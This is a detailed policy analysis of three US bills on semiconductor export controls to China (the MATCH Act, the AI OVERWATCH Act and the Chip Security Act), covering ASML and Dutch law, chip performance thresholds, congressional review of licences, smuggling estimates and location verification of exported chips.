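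EU law might leave room for a compromise. The Netherlands already assesses export licence applications individually, yet it has never let ASML send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Handling immersion machines the same way might satisfy the bill's test of "the same practical effect". But if the Dutch government promised Washington that it would refuse every application, it would not be judging each one on its merits, and ASML or a Chinese customer might challenge its decisions in court.

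Even if the Dutch government is right that the choice belongs to it, it could be wrong to let SMIC buy so many machines. Sjoerdsma accepts that national security should outweigh other concerns in export control, and he calls the Dutch approach "surgical", meaning that it targets particular dangers rather than a whole country's industry. Supporters of the bill doubt that anyone can be so precise with a large factory, since SMIC can move staff, parts and knowledge from an ordinary production line to an advanced one.

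### Whether uneven rules hand sales to foreign rivals

American supporters of the bill also argue on commercial grounds that the orders Lam has to refuse go to Tokyo Electron. The House committee on China took this view in October 2025. It found that Chinese customers spent about $38 billion in 2024 with the five companies in the table, or 39% of those companies' combined sales. The committee recommended broader controls that allies would share.

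The table is weak evidence for the argument. Tokyo Electron relied on China more than any of the American companies did, but its financial year ended in March 2025, earlier than the others, and Chinese buying was falling from a peak. In the previous financial year, China's share was about 44% at Tokyo Electron and about 42% at Lam. Such a small difference does not suggest that American rules had moved a large part of Lam's business to Japan. Sales may still have shifted at the most restricted factories, where the rules differ most, but the companies do not publish the factory-level figures needed to test that.

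The argument that export limits protect American toolmakers from foreign competition hardly works for ASML, because no American company makes a competing lithography machine. If the United States stopped all of ASML's sales to China, Applied Materials and Lam would gain nothing directly. They might also lose orders for other equipment if Chinese factories could no longer expand. Congress can still defend the limits on immersion machines as a way to slow China's chip industry.

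The United States could also make the rules equal by relaxing its own controls to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, which would help Lam just as much. Supporters of the bill reject this because they want China to have fewer machines. Their case therefore rests mostly on security, and the commercial argument mainly explains why American companies might accept the cost.

### Whether tighter limits would speed up Chinese toolmaking

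Dutch and European officials and Chinese scholars say the bill would speed up China's development of rival technology. Their reasoning is sensible, because a factory that can buy a dependable ASML machine has little reason to risk production on an untested Chinese one. If the United States cut off the foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers would gain customers, and with them more revenue and more knowledge of how their machines fail in daily use.

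China was trying to replace foreign equipment before the MATCH Act. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the United States broadly restricted chipmaking equipment. In December 2025, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to use domestic machines for at least half the equipment in new capacity, though they made allowances for advanced production lines where no good Chinese machine existed. If Beijing was already making factories buy Chinese machines, a ban on selling China foreign machines would add less to its efforts.

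Chinese factories made about 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, roughly a tenth more than in 2024, according to official statistics. The growth shows that China can make ordinary chips in enormous numbers, but not that it can do without ASML, because many of the factories use imported equipment. The total also does not measure how advanced the chips are, since it counts a simple chip for a washing machine the same as an AI processor.

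China's progress in building chipmaking machines has been uneven. Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, increased its revenue by about 30% in the first half of 2025, and Chinese companies sell usable machines for etching, cleaning and depositing materials. Lithography is much further behind. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion lithography machine from a Shanghai start-up. That December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

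Both reports are about a year old, and the work has presumably advanced since, but a machine on trial is still far short of hundreds of machines that run reliably every day. ASML took many years to get from its own extreme ultraviolet prototype to regular production. Chinese engineers might be quicker because they know the method works and can study ASML machines already in the country. But they also have to build up suppliers of lenses, light sources and other parts that few companies in the world can make.

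The bill's effect probably depends on the type of machine. A ban on foreign etching equipment could help Naura quickly, because it already has products to sell. A ban on immersion machines would leave Chinese factories short of them for longer, as Congress intends. The House committee's version allows for this difference better than the Senate text, because it would let officials take a machine off the list once China caught up.

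The Chinese government opposes the MATCH Act, which suggests that it expects at least a painful delay. Opponents of the bill therefore overstate their case when they claim, as the headline of Chen's article does, that "restrictions only lead to stronger China". China might still end up with a stronger industry after ten years of forced investment, and Congress would then have given up a lasting source of influence for a few years' lead.

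### China's threats and its interest in restraint

China criticised the MATCH Act in May, shortly before talks with the United States in Beijing. In July, after reports that the Senate would add the act and two other chip bills to the defence package, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

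The more serious threat is a Chinese decree against what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the decree lets China take countermeasures against foreign laws that it believes harm its sovereignty, security or companies. China has also announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. The countermeasures can apply outside China, so Beijing could extend its jurisdiction to European companies, much as it accuses Washington of doing.

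ASML could be caught between the two. If Commerce ordered ASML to stop repairing SMIC's machines and ASML obeyed, China could put it on the list and perhaps restrict its remaining business there. If ASML kept sending engineers, it would face American fines and might lose Cymer's light sources. It would almost certainly obey the United States, because it can manage without Chinese customers but not American parts.

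A Dutch law with the same effect might protect ASML a little, since the company could say it was following its own government's rules. But China could then retaliate against the Netherlands, as it did in October 2025 after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's chips from China, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. In June, Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about how China might respond to the MATCH Act.

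China also has reasons not to punish ASML. Its chipmakers want spare parts and visits from the company's engineers for as long as they can get them, and driving ASML out would achieve part of what the MATCH Act is meant to do. For now, Beijing is trying to stay on good terms with the Dutch government. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited China on 25 November and told reporters that his government was working to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, then issued a joint declaration on the importance of continuing to consult each other about export controls.

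## The AI OVERWATCH Act: a ban on the best chips and a vote in Congress on others

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers finished AI chips rather than the machines that make them. It would bar the Commerce Department from licensing exports of the most powerful chips to China, and would require officials to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing less powerful ones. Under the House text, Congress could block one of those licences by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The ban would last 18 months in the version that senators planned in July 2026 to include in their defence bill.

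Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026. His co-lead is Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to FDD Action (2026). The other original cosponsors are the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, who lead the Senate versions of the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada.

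Representative Brian Mast introduced the House counterpart, H.R. 6875, in December 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it in January, soon after BIS published its rule on H200 sales. In late June, Mast submitted an updated text as an amendment to the defence bill.

### Which chips the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) separates "covered" chips, which officials may license for China under conditions, from "restricted" chips, which they may not license at all. Mast's June text uses the same definitions. The definitions rely on total processing performance, a score BIS already uses, and performance density, which is roughly that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each fell below the performance limit, and the buyer could connect them.

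A chip is covered if BIS already lists it as an advanced AI chip, if it is much the same as one on that list, or if it meets any of these tests:

- a score of at least 4,800;
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a connection to other chips of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two.

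A covered chip is restricted if it scores at least 21,000, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 21. The limits are much lower for chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026. These chips are restricted if they meet any of the first three tests in the list above.

| Chip | Approximate score | Status under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 2,400 | Covered, because of its fast memory |
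| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Restricted |
| Any data-centre chip first sold in 2027 that scores 5,000 | 5,000 | Restricted |

The H200 has a density of about 19, so it falls below both limits for older chips. The lower limits for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing a weakened Blackwell to score just under 21,000, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier rules. But those limits do not count memory speed, so Nvidia could still release a new chip with about the H20's score and much faster memory, and apply for a licence to sell it. Such a chip would be poor for training a large model but useful for running one, because memory speed often determines how fast a model can answer.

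The bill also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. This leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, including those from the Blackwell generation, although existing export rules still apply to the fastest gaming cards.

### The 18-month bar

Under S. 4456, BIS would have to refuse every licence to send a restricted chip to a company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The bill contains no waiver for special cases. The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy a B200, and neither could a German carmaker's data centre in Shanghai.

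BIS already reviews B200 sales to China under a presumption of denial, so the ban would change little at first. It is meant to stop BIS from relaxing that policy. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as support for the president because it "codifies" his restrictions and extends them for 18 months.

The ban in S. 4456 as introduced has no end date, and Mast's June text uses the same wording. According to the July news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. The two years may refer to a different clause, which keeps the bill's technical limits fixed until 24 months after Commerce sends Congress a strategy on AI. H.R. 6875 as introduced kept them fixed for 18 months, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

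If the ban itself expires, BIS can again license Blackwell chips under its own rules. If only the limits become adjustable, the ban continues until BIS raises those limits, which would require a majority vote of an interagency committee and a finding of no harm to national security. Banks's summary seems closer to describing a ban that expires.

If the defence bill became law on 31 December 2026 and the period began that day, it would end on 30 June 2028. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the administration that the sponsors want to bind would have more than six months to approve Blackwell sales. By then the B200 would be about four years old, and approving its sale would be a smaller concession than it would be now.

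### What officials would have to tell Congress

For covered chips such as the H200, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a copy of each application and proposed licence. The documents would list the buyer, the number of chips and the licence conditions. BIS could not avoid this by issuing one general licence for many sales. The requirement has no minimum size, so it would apply even to an order for eight H200s.

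S. 4456 as introduced also requires officials to certify that:

- the buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and will not do so;
- the sale will not harm the US defence industry or make covered chips harder for Americans to get;
- the sale will not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
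- the sale will not harm national security.

Read strictly, the requirement about installed computing power could block almost any sale by itself. Selling 10,000 H200s to a buyer in Shanghai would add to China's computing power and shrink the American lead, unless the sale also led to more chips in the United States. Officials could argue that such a small change has no real effect, or that the buyer would have used Chinese chips instead.

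The July version seems much easier to satisfy. According to Banks's office, officials would certify that exports did not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing limits on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. Nvidia already has to meet similar conditions under the January 2026 rule. The July version would therefore put much of current policy into law, whereas the April bill could have ended most H200 sales without formally banning them.

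| | Senate bill, 30 April | Mast's amendment, late June | Senate defence bill version, as Banks summarised it in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on restricted chips | No end date | No end date in the ban itself | 18 months |
| Certifications for other chips | Military use, US supply, lead in computing power, national security | Same as the Senate bill | US supply and factory capacity, existing limits on users and uses, remote access |
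| Power to block a licence | None; notice only | Joint resolution | Not mentioned |
| Existing licences for China | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not mentioned |

S. 4456 gives Congress no blocking power, which is easy to miss because supporters often describe the two chambers' bills as one proposal. The defence bill language, as it stood in December, would give Congress 30 days to block licences, according to Faisal, whose article does not name the kind of resolution. Mast's amendment is the clearest guide to how the blocking process would work.

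### One H200 licence, from application to veto

If Mast's text became law, Nvidia could not get a license to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai until Commerce had sent Congress its "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which must cover subjects such as how many AI chips China can make. BIS would have to refuse every application for a covered chip within one business day until 14 days after Commerce sent the strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so delays at Commerce could prolong this freeze indefinitely.

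If Commerce had finished the strategy and the freeze were over, Nvidia could apply for a licence, and BIS would review the sale with other departments. If they decided to approve it and the two committees received the licence papers and certifications on Monday 1 March 2027, BIS could not issue the licence before 31 March.

A member who objects introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. The only licensing details it may include are the chips' quantity and technical description and the buyer's name, which keeps other commercial information out of a public document. Both the House and Senate must pass the resolution. Opponents could filibuster it in the Senate, and supporters would then need 60 votes to reach a final vote.

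Suppose both chambers pass the resolution by 12 March and send it to the president that day. He has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, which gives him until 24 March. If he signs the resolution, or does nothing while Congress is in session, it becomes law and BIS cannot issue the licence. But he would probably veto the resolution, because his own administration proposed the sale.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could save the licence even if the rest of Congress opposed it. Mast's text blocks the licence only if Congress "enacts" the resolution before the 30 days are over, which in this example leaves less than a week for both override votes.

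If Congress missed the deadline, BIS could issue the licence on 31 March. Congress could still pass a law against the sale after that, but the chips might already have reached Shanghai.

The bill tries to allow for the summer recess by making officials wait 60 days before approving a licence if they send the papers between 10 July and 7 September. But the clause on joint resolutions still refers to 30 days, so Congress would apparently get no extra time to use the blocking power. This looks like a drafting mistake.

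### Why Congress cannot block a licence alone

Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* overstates the House bill's effect in reporting that it would give Congress "ultimate control" over these exports. The Constitution does not let Congress overrule officials by a simple vote.

The Supreme Court settled this in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa. Immigration officials decided not to deport him, but the law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House did. The Court ruled that the House had in effect tried to make law, because its vote changed the rights of someone outside Congress. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass a bill and present it to the president before it can become law.

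The same reasoning would apply to Nvidia's licence. A resolution of one chamber could express disapproval but could not bind BIS. A concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president, could not bind BIS either. A joint resolution can, because it goes to the president.

Mast's clause adds little to Congress's existing powers, because Congress can already pass a law forbidding a particular chip sale, by the same votes and with the same risk of a veto. The waiting period is the useful part of the bill. Without it, members might learn of a licence only after the chips had left.

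### The record on arms sales

The bill's supporters cite the review of foreign arms sales as its model. According to FDD Action (2026), the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales". That process has changed since 1976. The original law let Congress stop a sale by concurrent resolution, but Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1986, after *Chadha* had made the old method unenforceable.

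No joint resolution has stopped an arms sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt in the Senate got more than 46 votes.

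Congress has had more influence over arms sales before the formal vote. The State Department normally shows large sales to senior members of the two foreign affairs committees in advance, and for decades it usually waited until they were satisfied before proceeding. Senator Bob Menendez used this custom to hold up a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey while he chaired the Senate committee. The custom has no legal force, and administrations of both parties have sometimes ignored it. The heads of the committees that receive chip licences could try to establish a similar custom, but the bill does not require BIS to consult them before the 30 days begin.

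Arms sales law also has a fast track in the Senate that lets supporters of a resolution force a vote after a short wait and prevents opponents from filibustering. The section that Mast's amendment would add to ECRA has no such procedure. Congress would have the same 30 days to pass a chip resolution as an arms resolution, but the chip resolution would be harder to pass unless Congress added a fast track elsewhere.

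In other ways a chip resolution might do better. Most arms buyers are American allies, whom members of Congress worry about offending, but few members would worry about offending a cloud company in Shanghai. The arms law also lets the president skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as the Trump administration did for the 2019 sales. The chip bill has no emergency exception, so officials would have to wait even if the president thought a sale urgent.

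### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would loosen controls for some American companies operating abroad. Commerce would designate "trusted United States persons", who could send covered chips to many countries without the licence that BIS now requires. A trusted company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and could not send them to China, Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The exemption would include restricted chips such as Blackwell, because they are a subset of covered chips. A trusted American cloud company could, for example, send B200s to its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates without a licence.

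Commerce would have 90 days to ask for public comments and write the standards. To qualify, a company would need to:

- protect its chips against theft, diversion and unauthorised remote access;
- keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern;
- check its customers' identities;
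- prefer chips and parts from factories that support American chipmaking;
- go through an annual audit or formally attest to its compliance.

The exemption depends on who owns the chips, and its text does not prohibit a trusted company from renting them to Chinese customers. Commerce could prohibit this through the standards on customers and remote access. The language Senator McCormick backed for the defence bill may also limit such rentals.

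The programme would not cover allied companies at first. A French cloud company building the same data centre in the Emirates would still need a licence, although BIS would have to consider extending the programme to some allied countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the House bill for combining congressional oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies". As written, the bill would mostly speed up exports to American companies' own sites in those countries.

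### Flexibility and lost sales

The White House's AI adviser criticised the House bill. An analysis published by Lawfare described the bill as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. The ban would take Blackwell chips out of trade talks with Beijing, where a president might offer them in return for easier access to rare earth metals. It would also prevent officials from changing the policy quickly if Chinese companies began making chips as good as the B200. The ban would then reduce Nvidia's sales without denying China much.

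In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Banks said he wanted to "bolster President Trump's national security strategy". This answers the objection only while the president wants to keep his present policy. If he changed his mind, the law would stop him, which is much of the reason for passing it. Many of the bill's supporters think the US should not use access to the best chips in negotiations at all. The 18-month limit is a reasonable compromise with those who disagree, since Congress would have to revisit the question before the chips became obsolete.

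The other main objection is about sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Warren replied that companies' desire for profit could override national security.

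The ban on Blackwell would not end any legal sales Nvidia is making now. The freeze on older chips could have stopped Hopper sales worth about $9.6 billion a year at the last reported rate. But Nvidia has already halted those shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the bill's immediate cost to Nvidia looks small. FDD Action argues that American companies also want these chips and should not have to wait behind Chinese buyers.

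The long-term cost is harder to estimate, because customers who switch to Huawei's chips may not come back when the ban ends. Under the bill, officials would study whether access to American chips would persuade China to reduce its own chipmaking, but only after the ban had begun. Beijing's delay in letting in the H200 suggests that access would not, since a government that preferred buying American chips to developing its own would have had little reason to wait.

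## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

Smugglers can get around a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China by buying them in Malaysia and moving them to China. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as location tracking or inspections. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but nobody has a reliable count of how many.

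### How many restricted chips have reached China

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts would mean that 750,000 to one million restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Nanos and colleagues have tracked the supply chain for years and consistently count more processors leaving the countries that make them than they can find in data centres outside China.

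The gap between Taiwanese and Chinese customs figures does not by itself prove smuggling, because two countries' trade statistics rarely agree. Taiwan's figures do not match those of the United States either.

The prices are harder to explain innocently. In 2026 the average server on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost more than the average server Taiwan sent to the United States, where companies were buying enormous quantities of AI hardware. Licensed H200s should not have come by these routes, because BIS's easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States. Some of the servers may have held weaker chips that China could lawfully buy, but those probably don't account for the full $11 billion.

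Other estimates are lower, though they cover shorter periods. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. Smuggling SemiAnalysis's total would take more than five years at the think tank's median rate, so either smuggling has sped up greatly or one of the estimates is very inaccurate.

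The criminal cases involve far fewer chips, but the evidence is much better. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. That November they charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property. In December, on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

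In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later, and the indictment had given the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Supporters also cite DeepSeek. ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026) reports that the House committee on China concluded the laboratory had used advanced Nvidia chips. This alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because DeepSeek reported using H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could sell there until late 2023.

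### What Commerce would have to require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705) on 8 May 2025. His office says the bill would require controlled AI chips to have a location verification mechanism within six months, and require exporters to tell BIS if their chips have gone somewhere other than their intended destination.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, the same month. His original cosponsors included John Moolenaar and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require chips to have mechanisms that verified their location.

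Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changed 180 days to one year and "outfitted with" to "secured by". The second change matters because the draft also allowed audits and inventories, which can secure a chip without anyone installing anything on it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed to be confident that its exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

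On 28 June Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the House defence bill. His amendment, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, shows in detail how the requirement might work. It would accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- inspectors periodically visit the buyer's approved site to audit or count the chips;
- an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable periodically attests that it still has all its chips (American companies must also certify that they have kept continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal);
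- a trusted server checks a chip's location with a timed signal, or "ping";
- the company uses another method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Johor might only have to sign a statement twice a year, while a Malaysian competitor might have to install tracking software and admit inspectors. Commerce could even rely on audits and signed statements alone, without tracking any chips electronically.

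The bill still seemed to offer that choice in December. Faisal described the version bound for the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged" so officials could tell which country it went to. That is only one of the methods the June text would accept.

If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to start studying the possible mechanisms and their costs that day. It would send Congress its recommendations by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of 2027. It could require only techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law. A second study, of stronger mechanisms, would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could take two more years to require any of them.

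| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a mechanism | Location verification | Location checks, audits and other methods | Location checks, audits and other methods |
| Reports to BIS of suspected diversion | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
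| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that these deadlines were far too long given how fast AI was advancing. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticised the word "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. The bill does not forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

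The change to the reporting duty may matter more. The March text required Commerce's final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a destination of concern, and whenever they found evidence of tampering. The June text says only that the rule "may include" such a duty. If a thousand chips in Johor stopped responding to Nvidia's checks, existing rules would forbid Nvidia to service or resell them if it knew they had been illegally diverted, but generally would not require it to report a suspicion. Without a reporting duty, BIS might not hear about the problem for months.

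The June text would let BIS itself verify the ownership and location of any exported covered chip, and keep a record of where each one is and who is using it. Rehman thought this record should be mandatory, partly because governments might later need it to verify a treaty on AI.

The requirements would cover only products designed or marketed for data centres, and exclude ordinary processors and network switches. They would apply to designers such as Nvidia but not to companies such as TSMC that only manufacture the chips. Breaking them would count as a violation of ECRA and carry the same penalties.

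The largest gap is again in the United States. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply its rules to chips there, so a company in Houston could buy 500 H200s for domestic use without any security mechanism. If it then smuggled them to China, it would be unlikely to install one first. The California, Florida and Texas cases all involved companies in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues believe the country is the largest source of re-exported chips. Nvidia could narrow this gap by putting the same software on every chip, but American customers would not have to run it.

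### What a timed signal can show

The ping method depends on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies at once. To confirm that the reply comes from the right chip, the server can include a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

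greatest possible distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in nearby Johor. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be there or anywhere else on the Chinese mainland, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

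A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 45 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network, or connected by a roundabout cable route. The delay gives officials a reason to look further, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

Checks from several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but real networks limit the precision. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays inside the data centre affect the result.

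That is more than enough precision for Johor. Locating chips would be harder in Taiwan, because the strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A server on the west coast there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the nearest part of China as the chip's location.

Location also does not show who is using a chip. If a laboratory in Hangzhou rented the cluster in Johor, every chip would pass the test, whether or not the operator had the licence that BIS's November rule requires. The Chip Security Act therefore would not substitute for the rules on remote access.

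A chip that does not respond is the most difficult case, because it might be in China but might also be broken, in storage, or on a network its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 1% of 100,000 chips were out of service on a given day, 1,000 would fail to respond even if none had been smuggled. This is presumably why the bill would give companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure.

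Location checks would show BIS roughly when a chip disappeared and who had it last, while the records were fresh and the company still wanted more chips. That information might have shortened the Megaspeed investigation. The checks could not recover a chip that was already in Shenzhen.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors and uses signal delay and telemetry (data that servers send about their operation) to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small number compared with Nvidia's sales, since ByteDance's project in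 Malaysia alone was to have about 36,000 processors.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the software is free and that Nvidia also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. The company will also send inspectors to sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

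The announcement weakened the industry's claim that such checks might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. Eighteen days after that report, Nvidia required some customers to use its own tracking tool.

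Nvidia's policy is still much narrower than the bill. It applies to neoclouds, but a smuggler may buy through a server dealer or a company like Janford Realtor. It does not bind AMD, and Nvidia could relax it once Congress lost interest. The bill would also let Commerce set the standard and check the results, whereas Nvidia's policy leaves Nvidia, which earns money from selling the chips, to decide how thoroughly to look for missing ones.

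### Security, privacy and cost

Any software that reports on a chip from outside might give an attacker a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised this objection to the original Senate bill. Nvidia sells the same chips to the American government and its allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive systems were or disable them. The original bill also required officials to study ways to change how a chip worked after export, which could have led to a remote "kill switch".

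Huizenga's June text addresses much of this. It specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, "geofencing" (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), physical changes to hardware, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. A timed reply needs none of these. However, the text does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. If Nvidia put the same software on its American chips for convenience, a flaw in it could affect those too. Audits avoid this risk, which is a good reason to keep them as an option.

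Some critics worry more about how the requirement would look to foreign customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations, but argued that a government mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology. China's internet regulator has already used this argument. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

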